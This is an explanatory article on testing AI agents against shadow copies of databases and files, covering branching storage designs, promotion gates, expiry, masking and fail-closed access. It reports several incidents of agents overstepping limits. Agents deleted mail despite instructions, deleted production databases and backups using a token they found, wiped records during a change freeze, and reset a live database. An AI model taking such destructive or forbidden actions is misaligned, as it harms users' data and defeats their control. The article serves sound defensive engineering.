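# Trials of AI Agents on Shadow Copies of Data: Expiring Writes, Promotion Gates and Leaks

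## What a trial on a shadow copy is

A trial on a shadow copy lets an AI agent do realistic work before anyone depends on the result. The agent is a language model that can call tools to query a database, edit files or send messages. During the trial, its writes go to a separate copy of an organisation's data. By default, these writes expire after a set time, and they reach the data that customers and other programs use only if they pass a check. Trials use a shadow copy because some of an agent's mistakes appear only on realistic data, and those mistakes are harmful on live data.

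In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, told OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. It deleted mail anyway and kept going while she typed orders to stop. According to her explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026), the inbox was so big that the agent reached the limit of the model's working memory and compacted the conversation, replacing the earlier part with a shorter version that left out her instruction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had run well for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. More weeks there would probably not have exposed the fault, because the toy inbox was apparently too small to force a compaction.

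Besides size, made-up test data lack the order and timing of real events, according to *AgileLog* (Bhat, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a storage design for agents that work on event streams. Someone testing a fraud detector, for example, wants the fake frauds mixed into a real sequence of transactions, because the corner cases depend on what happened just before and after.

Live data would supply all of this realism, but an agent could delete it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had found a long-lived access token on disk, and the cloud provider Railway ran the deletion immediately, as Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own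 account. The OECD entry, whose summary is machine-written, also lists significant data loss, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since recovered everything. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the same interface would stay reversible for 48 hours. In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit wiped live records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze that was supposed to stop all changes to production, Fortune (2025) reported.

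### One write, from request to promotion or expiry

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether an AI agent can handle two parts of its customer support, correcting orders and issuing refunds. On Monday at 09:00 the shop copies its order database and sets the agent to work on real complaints. The copy expires 72 hours later, on Thursday at 09:00. In that time the agent changes 40 order rows and requests 12 refunds. Each refund consists of a new row in the database and a call to a payment company that moves the money, so the trial produces 52 written rows and 12 requested payments.

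In one of the 40 changes, the agent corrects the delivery address on an order because the customer has moved. This update must not reach the *live system*, the data and services that real users and other programs depend on. Here, the live system consists of the order database, the warehouse program that reads it, the mail server and the payment company. The agent addresses the update to the order database by its usual name, but during the trial that name leads to the *shadow copy*, a writable copy of live data that receives the agent's writes. All the names that lead to the copy in this way, including those of databases, tables, file paths, queues and network addresses, make up the *shadow namespace*. When a database or file system can itself make a named copy from a chosen point in time, its makers usually call the copy a *branch*.

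Few shops would duplicate every row for this. With *copy-on-write*, the original and the copy share stored data until one side changes it, and the system stores only the changes separately. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a design for training agents that operate computers, has a formula for what the agent then sees. Without its subscripts it is

V = b ⊕ δ

where b is the base data, which nobody may alter, δ is the private set of changes made in one environment, and ⊕ means laying the second over the first. Reads come from V and writes go into δ. The agent therefore sees the corrected address as soon as it has written it, and can go on to the next step of the complaint. The warehouse program reads live data and still finds the old one.

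In the shop, b, the *base version*, is the state of the orders on Monday at 09:00. Live orders keep changing after that. By Wednesday the customer may have phoned a clerk with a third address, and the agent's correction, though right when the agent made it, would then overwrite a better one. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) describes the general problem, which is that the data an agent saw when it planned a write may have changed by the time the write takes effect. The paper adds that many such changes are harmless. In its example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and may be used. A routine audit entry or a failed validation would then raise the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation would make the snapshot unfit for use. A trial has to record its base version for anyone to detect a change, but a changed version number alone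 does not make a write wrong.

*Promotion* applies the address correction to the live system after it passes the *promotion gate*, a set of required checks and approvals. If the correction isn't promoted, it reaches its *expiry* on Thursday at 09:00 and stops being valid, so nobody has to remember to clean it up. Engineers often call the allotted period the time to live, or TTL. A process that was paused when the deadline passed may still resume and try to write. To prevent this, storage can require a *fencing token*, a number that increases each time write access changes hands, and reject any writer that holds an older one.

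Refunds are harder to handle than addresses because a copy of the database doesn't include the payment company. A payment is an *outside action*, an effect beyond the copied data, like an email or a call to another firm's service. During the trial, the 12 payment calls wait unsent in an *outbox* until the shop approves or discards them. A call that went through on Tuesday would be a *leak*, an effect of the trial that reaches something outside it before promotion. Leaks also occur when data only appear to be copied. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer told his coding assistant to work on copies, but the copied folders contained links back to the originals, and the assistant deleted about 48,000 live files through them.

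### Four arrangements that resemble it

A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and operating-system functions a program can reach. A trial needs those limits, but it also needs a way to decide which results to keep. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's effects until it has checked the whole task. In one example, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder, so it broke no sandbox rule, but it was about to delete more files than policy allowed. Cordon held the deletions as pending changes, compared their number with the limit and discarded them. Across 45 risky workflows, stand-ins for existing defences, including sandboxing, stopped 14 before any effect took hold, and Cordon stopped all 45. The team built both the workflows and the stand-ins, so the figures illustrate what existing defences can miss but don't measure how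 often that happens in practice.

A staging environment is a long-lived second installation of a system, which developers share and use to rehearse releases. Several people change its data, which were often invented or copied long ago. Developers move code from staging to production, but nobody expects them to move the data. In a trial on a shadow copy, the data may move to production, so the copy needs a known base version and a single writer whose changes a reviewer can list. Labelling an environment "staging" does not by itself protect production. Techzine reports that the PocketOS agent was working on a task in a staging environment when a problem with credentials led it to use a token that also worked on production.

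With shadow traffic, engineers send copies of live requests to a candidate system while the current one keeps answering users. They compare the answers and discard the candidate's. The shop could send each complaint to both a clerk and the agent, and act only on the clerk's decision. This is a good test for a program that gives one answer per request. But an agent that works in steps needs its first write to persist while it decides on the second, and shadow traffic by itself provides no place to store that write. Bhat and colleagues describe a design that falls between shadow traffic and a shadow copy. Their "continuous fork" keeps receiving new live records after the copy is made, as shadow traffic would, and holds the agent's own records privately among them. The owner can later promote the fork to keep the agent's work.

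A canary release sends a small share of real users to the new version and increases the share if nothing goes wrong, so any errors affect those users. For the shop, a canary release would mean letting the agent correct, say, one live order in a hundred, which makes sense after a trial but is a poor substitute for one.

### Other names, and where the idea comes from

People who build these systems have not settled on "shadow namespace" or any other term. Chen and colleagues write of shadow state. Bhat and colleagues fork a log and promote the fork. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, give each attempt by an agent a "branch context" and commit it. *CUA-Sandbox* composes overlays, and other designs stage writes or run them speculatively. The mechanics overlap heavily, but the rules differ, and a builder who adopts a tool also adopts its rules. In Wang and Zheng's file system,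 the original is read-only while branches exist, and the first branch to commit invalidates the others, so there are no merge conflicts. This suits a coding agent trying three repairs at once, but it would stop the shop from updating its live data for the three days of its trial.

Trials on shadow copies draw on ideas older than language models. The idea that a group of writes takes effect together or not at all comes from database transactions, and operating-system researchers later extended it beyond databases. Wang and Zheng trace this work from Speculator to TxOS. Speculator (2005) let programs run ahead on a guess and held back their output until the guess proved right. With "speculations" (2006), a process ran on from a checkpoint and its owner decided whether to accept the result. TxOS (2009) brought transactions to the operating system. Copy-on-write storage, in file systems such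 as ZFS and Btrfs, made the copies quick to make and small to store. Agents have mainly increased the volume of copies and rollbacks. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans did and rolled back 50 times as often.

### Why an ordinary transaction is not enough

A database transaction can already undo an agent's writes. The shop might open one on Monday, let the agent work inside it, and commit or roll back on Thursday. For a task that takes a few seconds in one database, a transaction is the right tool and a shadow copy is unnecessary.

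A transaction is unsuitable for a trial that lasts three days. Once it has changed an order row, it normally locks that row until it ends, so a clerk who wants to edit any of the 40 orders has to wait for the agent. It also usually belongs to one open connection, and if a network fault or a restart drops that connection, the database discards the work. The reviewer can't look at the 52 rows before the commit makes them live, because databases normally hide uncommitted changes from every other session. A shadow copy persists without holding locks on the original, and anyone with permission can open it. Liu and colleagues also object that transactions are designed for one linear thread of work, whereas agents try several alternatives that have to be kept separate.

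Rolling back the refund row does not reverse a payment that another tool has already sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of the usual remedies. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but cannot recall an email. Compensation, in which each step has a second action that reverses it, works only where a correct reversal exists. Locks on single calls do not cover the time when the agent has read something and is still planning, and locks on the whole workflow delay people doing unrelated work. Grouping the effects of several tools into one transaction does not show that earlier conflicting work has finished.

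The Atomix paper tested some of this on simulated retail support tasks, similar to the shop's, by making 30% of tool calls fail on purpose. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, while compensation and several other methods finished between 0 and 7%. Checkpointing with replay finished 16 of 30 and fell clearly behind only in other tests, including one with emails that could not be recalled. The fault rate was chosen as a stress test, and the samples were small. Still, compensation's poor results are a warning to anyone who plans to let an agent act and clean up afterwards. Atomix would not cover the shop's whole run from Monday to Thursday, because each transaction is meant to cover one phase of an agent's activity, not a whole long-running job.

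### Two decisions called promotion

On Thursday morning the shop may have to decide whether to accept the 52 rows and release the 12 payments. At some point it will also want to decide whether the agent may write directly to the order database. Engineers call both steps "promotion", but the two decisions require different evidence. For the first, a reviewer can compare each change with the complaint behind it and with the current live order. For the second, the shop has to predict how the agent will handle future complaints.

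The shop can decide whether to accept the changes separately from whether to give the agent live access. It could accept every change and still keep the agent on copies for another six months. It could also reject a correct address because a clerk has since entered a newer one, and that would not count against the agent. Yue treated the two decisions as one when she took weeks of good results on a toy inbox as grounds for letting the agent work on her real one. The risks also differ. If the shop wrongly accepts this batch, the direct damage is somewhere in a list of 52 rows and 12 payments, whereas with live access there is no such list until the agent has acted.

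## Making the copy of databases and files

On Monday at 09:00 the shop needs a copy of its orders that the agent can read, change and read again as if it were the real database. A copy-on-write system can provide one if it follows strict rules about where it looks up each item.

### Reads, writes and deletions

BranchFS, the file system that Wang and Zheng built for agents, looks for a file first in the branch's own change layer, then in the change layers of the branch's ancestors, starting with the nearest, and finally in the base. It stops at the first entry it finds. If that entry is a *tombstone*, a marker that records a deletion, BranchFS reports that the file doesn't exist. The same search order works for database rows.

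Suppose the agent corrects the address on order 1041 and deletes order 1057, a duplicate that a customer placed by mistake. It leaves order 1063 alone. Both writes go into the change layer, and the base stays as it was:

| Order | Base, Monday 09:00 | Change layer | What the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 8 Mill Lane | 3 Station Road | 3 Station Road |
| 1057 | duplicate order | deletion marker | no such order |
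| 1063 | 21 High Street | nothing | 21 High Street |

Without the marker, a search for order 1057 would find nothing in the change layer, continue to the base and return the order that the agent had just deleted. When the agent requests all of a customer's open orders, the database has to merge the two layers, use the new version of 1041 instead of the old one and leave out 1057.

The markers are useful again at Thursday's review, because a deletion leaves no new row for the reviewer to look at. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version-control layer for the MatrixOne database that requires, among other things, explicit deletion markers. With them, the database can list the rows that a branch deleted without scanning the whole table.

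When someone makes a branch from another branch, the earlier branch becomes an ancestor of the new one. On Tuesday the shop might make a second copy from the first, to see how the agent handles the remaining complaints under different instructions. When the agent reads order 1041 in the second copy, the system finds nothing in that copy's own layer, so it checks the first copy's layer and returns 3 Station Road. It reads an order from the base only if neither copy has changed it. Each extra level is another place to check, so long chains can slow reads.

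All of this works only if the base doesn't change. Suppose the copy is made on Monday, and on Tuesday the warehouse marks order 1063 as shipped. If the agent's reads went through to the live table, the agent would see Tuesday's order status beside Monday's stock levels, a combination that never existed in the shop. Databases with branches avoid this by saving live changes as new versions too, and keeping Monday's version for as long as the copy is in use. A system that keeps no old versions has to prevent changes to the original, as BranchFS does.

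### How databases share data between branches

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) sorts branchable databases by which part of the system shares data between branches. That choice affects how long a branch takes to create, how fast it answers queries and how many resources a small change uses.

Xata and TigerData share data between branches in the storage system, below the database. They divide the disk into blocks, typically of 4 to 64 kilobytes, and give each branch an index of the blocks it uses. At first the index points to the parent's blocks. When the agent changes the address on order 1041, the storage system copies the block that holds it and updates the branch's index. The storage system doesn't track rows or tables, so changing a few bytes can require copying a whole block. Copying the index is quick, but each new branch also needs its own database process, which takes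 time to start.

Neon uses the write-ahead log, where a database records every change before altering the data. A Neon branch starts from a marked position in that log. The shop's live database and the trial share everything before Monday at 09:00, and each then continues its own log. To read a page of data that isn't in memory, Neon may have to rebuild it by replaying log entries, so the first read can be slow. Neon must also keep the old log for as long as any branch depends on it. Neon's *Use database branches as environments* explains that each branch has its own *compute*, a database server process with its own processor and memory, which shuts down when idle.

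Dolt stores a table as a tree with the rows in the leaves. It identifies every node by a hash, a short code computed from the node's contents. If the agent changes order 1041, Dolt writes a new leaf and new versions of the nodes above it, up to the root. The new root still points to all the unchanged parts of the old tree. A branch is a pointer to a root, so Dolt can create one almost instantly. It can also compare two branches quickly, because subtrees with the same hash must have the same contents, so Dolt can skip them. Reads are slower, since Dolt has to walk down the tree, often jumping between distant places on disk.

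MatrixOne, the database in the *Git4Data* paper, never alters an object after writing it, and a table is a list of such objects. It clones a table by copying this list. Gou and colleagues cloned a 100 GB table in 0.2 seconds, using about 300 kilobytes. Copying the same table row by row took almost two minutes and 34 GB.

In all of these designs, the original and the copy have to be in the same storage system. A shop whose orders are on an ordinary PostgreSQL server can't branch them in Neon or Dolt without first moving the data there. PostgreSQL itself has been able to make a copy-on-write clone since version 18, but only on a file system that supports it, such as XFS or Btrfs. Nobody else can be connected to the source database during the copy, so the warehouse program would have to disconnect on Monday morning. For a single trial, restoring last night's backup on another server may be easier.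 This takes longer and needs storage for a full copy, but it keeps the agent's queries off the hardware that serves customers.

### A separate schema or key prefix

The simplest way to make the copy is to keep it in the same database under a different name, which requires no branching. In PostgreSQL, a *schema* is a named group of tables within a database. The shop could create a schema called "trial", copy the orders table into it and set the agent's connection to look there first. In a key-value store, which keeps each item under a name, the shop could add a prefix to the agent's copies, so that the live item is "order:1041" and the agent's is "trial:order:1041". For two or three small tables, this may take only an afternoon.

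Such a copy separates little more than names. The trial and the live system still share a server, so a badly written query by the agent can slow the live checkout. If the copied table still takes its order numbers from the live table's counter, every order the agent creates uses up a real number. A stored procedure that explicitly names the live schema will write to it regardless of the agent's connection settings. Prefixes keep trial and live data separate only if every piece of code adds them, and a command to empty the store deletes both live and trial items unless access rules forbid it.

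Changes to the structure of the data are awkward too. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a small SQL database that runs in a web browser, says that copying the working data into a scratch table and reconciling it by hand is error-prone and doesn't cover schema changes. The shop can accept that limitation if the agent only corrects orders and issues refunds. If the agent may also add a column, a branch of the whole database is safer because it includes the table definitions.

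### What happens when agents branch constantly

A team at Columbia University released the BranchBench benchmark in April 2026 to test how well these databases handle agents that try many alternatives. The benchmark repeats a loop in which a worker picks a state in a tree of branches, makes a new branch from it, connects to the new branch, changes data or table definitions, runs queries to judge the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. The data resemble the shop's, with warehouses, stock, customers and orders.

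Ang and colleagues set up the loop to imitate five kinds of work. In software development, workers change table definitions and test the outcome. Failure reproduction replays past transactions to find the one that caused an error, while data cleaning tries competing repairs. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences and concentrates on the promising ones, with branches up to 25 levels deep. The simulation starts 1,000 branches from one state and plays out a different future in each. With a limit of two hours per workload, Neon and Dolt completed this many steps:

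| Workload | Total steps | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | all |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | all | all |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | all |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | unknown |

Neon's hosted service refused requests for more than 20 active branches at a time, so it got no further than 33 steps in the tree search. Dolt had no such cap and finished 170 steps before time ran out, though its reads kept getting slower. In the simulation, Dolt slowed down so much that it didn't shut down properly at the deadline, and the team couldn't collect its final count. The benchmark provides little evidence about block-level sharing because the tests hit undocumented request limits on TigerData, and Xata's staff switched off the team's access partway through.

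Neon was up to 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and up to 1,500 times slower at switching to one. But as branches deepened and changes accumulated, Dolt's reads were between 5 and 4,000 times slower than Neon's. The gap was widest for range reads, which fetch many neighbouring rows. For single rows, though, Dolt was faster, partly because the team ran it on its own server while every request to Neon crossed a network. The network also accounts for some of Neon's delay in creating branches, so the ratios reflect how the team ran the two products as well as how they are designed.

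Changes to table definitions also increased storage use. The software development workload took up 4 GB on Neon and 93 MB on Dolt, even though Neon completed fewer steps. Neon's usage figures start late and update only hourly, so Ang and colleagues advise treating them as rough orders of magnitude.

### Which trials the limits affect

The shop's trial, with one active branch and 52 written rows, is closer to a separate read test in BranchBench than to the headline figures. In that test, adding idle branches slowed neither Neon nor Dolt when only one branch was in use. Dolt's total throughput stopped growing at four active branches because they all shared one server. The slowdown of up to 4,000 times therefore applies to workloads in which many branches are busy and changes accumulate. Even if Neon takes several seconds to create the shop's branch, the delay hardly matters in a 72-hour trial.

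Many agents at work today are nearer to the shop's end of the range. A customer's account published by Neon describes a service that gives each coding agent its own branch. Creating a branch takes about 200 milliseconds, and the service runs at most four agents in parallel. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind the benchmark, writes that production workloads do not yet fully stress branchable databases. Liu and colleagues' comparison of agents with humans at Neon points to heavier use. But they give no absolute counts behind their ratios and don't say how they obtained them, so the ratios don't show that any one task needs thousands of branches.

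The limits do matter to someone who wants the agent to search hundreds of alternative plans, each on its own copy, or to run a few dozen trials at once. They might also matter to a team on Neon's free plan, which allows 10 branches per project, whether or not they are active. Ang and colleagues kept all other users off the database, so their results don't show how much a busy agent would slow down the live system next to it, even in a single trial.

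The experiments date from March 2026, and some of the systems have changed since or offer ways around the limits. Neon's *Select the right compute size with predefined compute configurations* (2024) already listed the cap of 20 active computes as the default, and DAPLab describes it as a soft limit. Customers can negotiate a different number. In September 2025, for example, Neon (2025) introduced a plan with custom branch limits for platforms that create databases for AI agents. Lakebase, a PostgreSQL service that uses Neon's technology, also still limits active computes, according to Databricks' *Branches*.

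DoltHub, the company that makes Dolt, partly accepted the criticism in its *BranchBench Performance Update* (June 2026). It acknowledged that Dolt underperformed on two kinds of query, including range reads, and set out to reproduce and fix the problem. A later comparison suggests that Dolt still struggled with very large numbers of branches. In September, Gou and colleagues reported running the simulation with 1,000 agents on a database of about 47 million rows. MatrixOne finished in 400 seconds, while Dolt had not finished after two hours. On the other four workloads, each run by five agents over 20 steps, Dolt finished but took 8 to 18 times as long as MatrixOne.

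*Git4Data* was written mostly by employees of MatrixOrigin, the company behind MatrixOne, so its comparison needs to be repeated independently. It also used the MySQL-compatible version of Dolt, while the Columbia team had tested the PostgreSQL-compatible one. Even so, MatrixOne's result is some evidence that a database can have both fast branching and fast reads, although the contrast between Neon and Dolt might suggest otherwise. With 1,000 agents, MatrixOne's main bottleneck was the processor time and disk access that all the branches shared.

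### Copying files

The shop's agent may also edit files, such as reply templates. The first time the agent changes a template, BranchFS copies the whole file into the branch's change layer, and later reads and writes use that copy. This is simple and works well for small and medium-sized files. It would work poorly for a database kept in a single large file, because BranchFS would copy the whole file even if the agent changed only one row.

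Among branches taken from the same state, BranchFS accepts only the first to commit. To commit a branch, it gathers the changed files and deletion markers, applies the deletions to the parent and copies the changed files over. It then raises a counter on the parent, which invalidates the other branches. Wang and Zheng reason that those branches are now based on outdated files and could silently damage the committed result. To abandon a branch, BranchFS discards its change layer, and the other branches continue.

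BranchFS also freezes the parent while branches exist, so the shop's staff couldn't correct a live template until the trial ended. To avoid this, the shop could copy the folder first and run BranchFS on top of the copy. The staff could then keep editing the originals, but the shop would have to reconcile the two sets of changes on Thursday. ZFS and Btrfs leave the original writable but have no built-in command for committing changes back to it.

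Wang and Zheng measured BranchFS on a computer with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. Creating a branch took 292 microseconds for a folder of 100 files and 310 microseconds for a folder of 10,000, so the number of files made almost no difference. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. Since a language model usually takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds to respond, these delays would add little to an agent's running time.

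BranchFS read large files at 19% of the normal speed, or at 82% with an option that lets the operating system read unchanged files directly. Writing was slightly faster than normal because, until a branch commits, BranchFS ignores programs' requests to make sure that their data are safely on disk. This is a risk in a long trial. If the power failed on Wednesday, the shop could lose work that the agent had treated as saved.

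The paper also proposes a new Linux system call, branch(), that would create the file branch and the processes working in it in one step, and reliably stop those processes at the end. Wang and Zheng had designed the call but not built it. BranchFS works without it, but whoever runs the trial has to confine and stop the agent's processes by other means. Some links inside a branch still lead to the original files, which can cause leaks.

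Copies of files and databases have to match each other. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that works in Python with an open database connection. If the system branches only the database, the Python program keeps outdated information about the tables in its memory. If it branches only the program, the agent's experimental changes go to the shared database and show up in other branches. The shop has the same problem if it copies the orders at 09:00 and the search index at 09:20, because the agent will find orders in one that are missing from the other. The simplest solution is to pause writes briefly while making both copies.

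The Columbia researchers are working on Checkpoint-lite, a tool that captures files and running programs together. In preliminary tests it saved 1 GB of memory and files in 1.5 seconds, while an existing combination of tools took 8.8 seconds. The tool is of little use in trials where the agent can restart from its files and database alone.

### What to put in the copy

Copy-on-write protects live data from the agent's writes but doesn't limit what the agent reads. If the language model runs on another company's servers, any row the agent reads may go there. The shop therefore has to decide how much customer data the trial justifies exposing. It has four main options.

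A full copy is the most realistic. It includes odd records, such as a customer with three accounts under two spellings or a 2019 order with no postcode, and the full number of rows, any of which may cause the agent to make a mistake. It also exposes every customer's data, though most customers have nothing to do with the complaints. With copy-on-write, a full copy costs hardly more than a small one. Databricks says that a Lakebase user who changes 1 GB on a branch of a 100 GB database pays for about 1 GB, as long as the branch has an expiry date. Because storage is cheap, people may be tempted to copy everything without asking whether the agent needs it.

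In a masked copy, invented values replace names, addresses and other personal details. Good masking is consistent across tables. If Anna Berg becomes Clara Holm in the customer table but not in the orders, the agent can't connect the two. Free text is harder to mask because customers sign their complaints and quote their own phone numbers. Some database services now do part of the masking. Neon added masking for branches in November 2025, according to its *Changelog*.

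Masking can spoil a trial whose writes the shop hopes to keep. If the copy contains invented addresses, the agent can't tell whether the address on order 1041 is wrong, and promoting a row that still has an invented address would damage a good order. The shop could mask the phone numbers, dates of birth and payment details, and keep real addresses only for orders with open complaints. Or it could mask everything, use the trial only to judge the agent, and promote no rows. Masking also adds to the storage bill, because it rewrites every row it touches and the branch no longer shares those rows with the original.

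Masking each value doesn't guarantee privacy either. The *Agentic Data Environments* paper describes an agent that may see only totals. The agent asks for a department's total travel expenses, and then for the same total without one employee. Each answer is allowed on its own, but the difference between them is that employee's claim. The paper's remedy is to control how data may flow and combine, as well as isolate the agent's writes.

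With a subset, the shop copies only the orders from, say, the past 30 days. It also has to copy every customer, product and payment record those orders refer to, or the agent will run into gaps that don't exist in the live system. A subset exposes far fewer people's data, but it leaves out old and unusual cases. It may also be too small to reveal faults that depend on volume, as Summer Yue's toy inbox apparently was. It makes sense for the shop to try a subset first, then a larger copy once the obvious faults are gone.

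A structure-only copy contains the tables, columns and rules but no rows. Neon offers this as a schema-only branch. Such a copy exposes almost no personal data and is enough to check that the agent connects to the copy and that its commands fit the tables. To test the agent's judgment, the shop would have to invent orders and complaints, so the test would have the weaknesses of made-up data.

### Secrets in the copy

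Whichever option the shop chooses, it has to remove stored secrets, meaning passwords, access tokens and the keys that let one program use another. Changing a copied order row leaves the original alone, but a copied key to the payment company still works. If the agent finds that key in a settings table and uses it, the payment company will move real money, however well the shop has isolated the database. The PocketOS agent found a token on disk, which shows how little an agent may have to search to find one.

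Masking tools that look for personal data may miss these secrets, which are stored in different places. The shop should check its settings tables, configuration files, backups and old versions of code. It should also look for customers' login sessions and password-reset links, which the agent could use to enter a real account. Where the trial needs a working key, the shop can insert one for the payment company's test mode. If the field were empty, the refund code would fail before the shop could learn anything about the later steps.

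A copied database may also include the original's users and their passwords. On Lakebase, changing an account on one branch doesn't affect the others. If the shop sets a new password for the agent's account on the copy, that password won't open the live database, and if it disables an account on the copy, the account stays active on the live database.

Overwriting a secret doesn't always remove it. MatrixOne, for example, keeps a table's recent history (24 hours in one configuration) and lets users query earlier versions. An agent could recover the secret by querying the settings table as it was before the clean-up. Dolt keeps the full history of its data, even for deleted branches.

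The shop can reduce this risk in two steps. First, it branches from the live data, masks that branch and removes the secrets, without giving the agent access. Then it makes the trial's copy from the cleaned branch. If branches on its system keep their parent's history, it should load the cleaned rows into a fresh database instead. The second copy also makes Thursday's review easier, because it differs from the cleaned branch only by the agent's writes. A comparison with Monday's live data would mix those 52 rows with thousands that the masking changed. The shop should not refresh the cleaned branch from the live database during the trial, because on Lakebase and similar services a reset restores the parent's data, including the secrets.

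## Keeping the agent's access inside the copy

Once the shop has cleaned its copy, the agent can change any order in it without harm. But the agent's machine may still be able to reach the server that holds the live orders, and one connection to the wrong database would defeat the purpose of the copy. The shop therefore points every name the agent uses to the copy. It also makes sure that the live system would refuse the agent, because someone setting up a trial will eventually miss a name.

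### Making each name lead to the copy

A program finds a database through a *connection string*, a line of text with the database's address, a user name and usually a password. Other resources have their own kinds of name. Files have paths, cloud storage keeps files in named containers called buckets, programs leave messages for each other in named queues, and machines on a network have host names. The shop's shadow namespace might look like this:

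| Name the agent uses | In live work | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Order database (connection string) | live orders | Monday's copy |
| Reply templates (path) | shared folder | branch of the folder |
| Invoices (bucket) | live invoices | copied invoices |
| Warehouse jobs (queue) | the warehouse program reads it | no program reads it |
| Payment company (host) | moves money | outbox |
| Loyalty points (connection string) | live points | error |

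The names stay the same as in live work, so the shop can test the agent with the instructions and code it would use later. The *runtime*, the program that starts the agent and carries out its tool calls, determines what each name refers to. It can put the copy's connection string where the agent's code reads it, and attach the branch of the templates folder under the folder's usual path. For host names, it can run a private name server that returns the outbox's address when a program looks up the payment company. Encrypted connections complicate this, because ordinary software rejects the connection unless the outbox has a valid certificate for the payment company's host name. Giving the agent a refund tool that writes directly to the outbox is often easier.

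The agent must not be able to change any of these settings. If they are in a file in its working folder, the agent may edit them while trying to repair a failed connection. The tools should also give the agent as few choices as possible. A tool that accepts only an order number and a new address is safer than one that accepts a connection string, because the first doesn't let the agent choose a database.

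### The July 2026 case: a live database in the disposable slot

In July 2026 a developer lost a live database because an agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, could select it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and reproduces the start of the developer's Reddit post. The developer wrote that they lost the entire database within ten minutes of trying Claude Code. The post adds that older models had helped build the same project and had never wiped it. That record was weak evidence of safety, since it may only mean that no earlier model had run the wrong command.

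The fullest retelling is *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), from a Russian security news site. The developer was reworking comparison pages on a personal website. He had connected the agent directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the content and the table definitions.

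The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. Older versions of Prisma need an empty scratch database, which its makers call a shadow database. Prisma replays all past changes to the table definitions (migrations) there to work out what the real database should look like. The scratch database contains no live data, so it isn't a shadow copy in the sense used here. Madden (2026) explains on the company's blog, in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, that Prisma empties it without asking at the start of every run. Prisma can usually create the scratch database itself, but hosted services often don't allow that. The user then has to supply an address, and the agent supplied the address of the live database.

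Prisma then emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations. According to Antipov, the reset affected all 22 tables and removed nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and likes. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent stopped to check for damage and then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other sources held much of the content, and according to the AI Incident Database, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of it.

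Antipov writes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The command fits that explanation, but the agent may instead have filled in a required address with the only one it had. Either way, it could not have entered the live address there if the runtime had supplied the scratch address and kept the live one from the agent. Prisma's documentation warned users not to enter the same address twice, but the software ran the command anyway.

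### Refusing a name that has no copy

The last row of the table matters most for safety. The shop either forgot its loyalty points database or decided not to copy it, so a request for that database has to *fail closed*. When the runtime finds no trial counterpart for a name, it returns an error instead of trying the live system.

When something is missing from the trial's copy or settings, software often falls back to the live system. In the simplest arrangement from the previous section, the copy is a schema called "trial" inside the live PostgreSQL database, and the agent's connection searches that schema first. If the connection searches the live schema second and nobody copied the refunds table, PostgreSQL writes the refund to the live table without reporting an error. The shop should therefore remove the live schema from the connection's search path, and also withdraw the agent's right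 to write to it, since the agent can still name it explicitly. Programs with a built-in default address are also dangerous, because if the trial's setting is missing or misspelled, they may connect to the default, which is often the live system.

Copy-on-write storage also reads from a lower layer when a row is missing from the copy's own changes. This is harmless because the lower layer holds Monday's data, which nobody can alter. But if a name is missing from the copy and is looked up outside it, the name can resolve to today's live data, and a write using that name can change that data.

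The runtime can also check that it has reached the right database before it writes anything. Madden describes such a check in Prisma 8, which no longer uses a scratch database. Each database carries a marker that records the exact version of its table definitions, and each migration specifies the version it starts from. If the two don't match, the migration stops before changing anything. Madden expects this to catch errors such as a wrong connection string.

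Prisma's marker would not distinguish a shadow copy from the live database. On Monday morning, the shop's copy has the same table definitions as the live database, and therefore the same marker, so a migration planned for the copy would also run on the live database. The shop needs a marker that only the copy has, such as a one-row table containing the trial's number. Someone adds this table after making the copy. Each time the runtime opens a connection, it checks for the row and closes the connection if the row is missing.

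Failing closed will interrupt some tasks, such as when a customer asks why her points are missing and the agent can't look them up. The runtime should log the request so that the staff can decide whether to copy the points as well. They should also word the error carefully. Madden points out that database tools often name the way around a warning in the warning itself, such as by telling the user to add a "force" option. An agent trying to make a command succeed will tend to follow the suggestion. A better error would name the resource, explain that it isn't part of the trial and tell the agent to go on to the next complaint.

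### PocketOS: a token for domains that could delete a database

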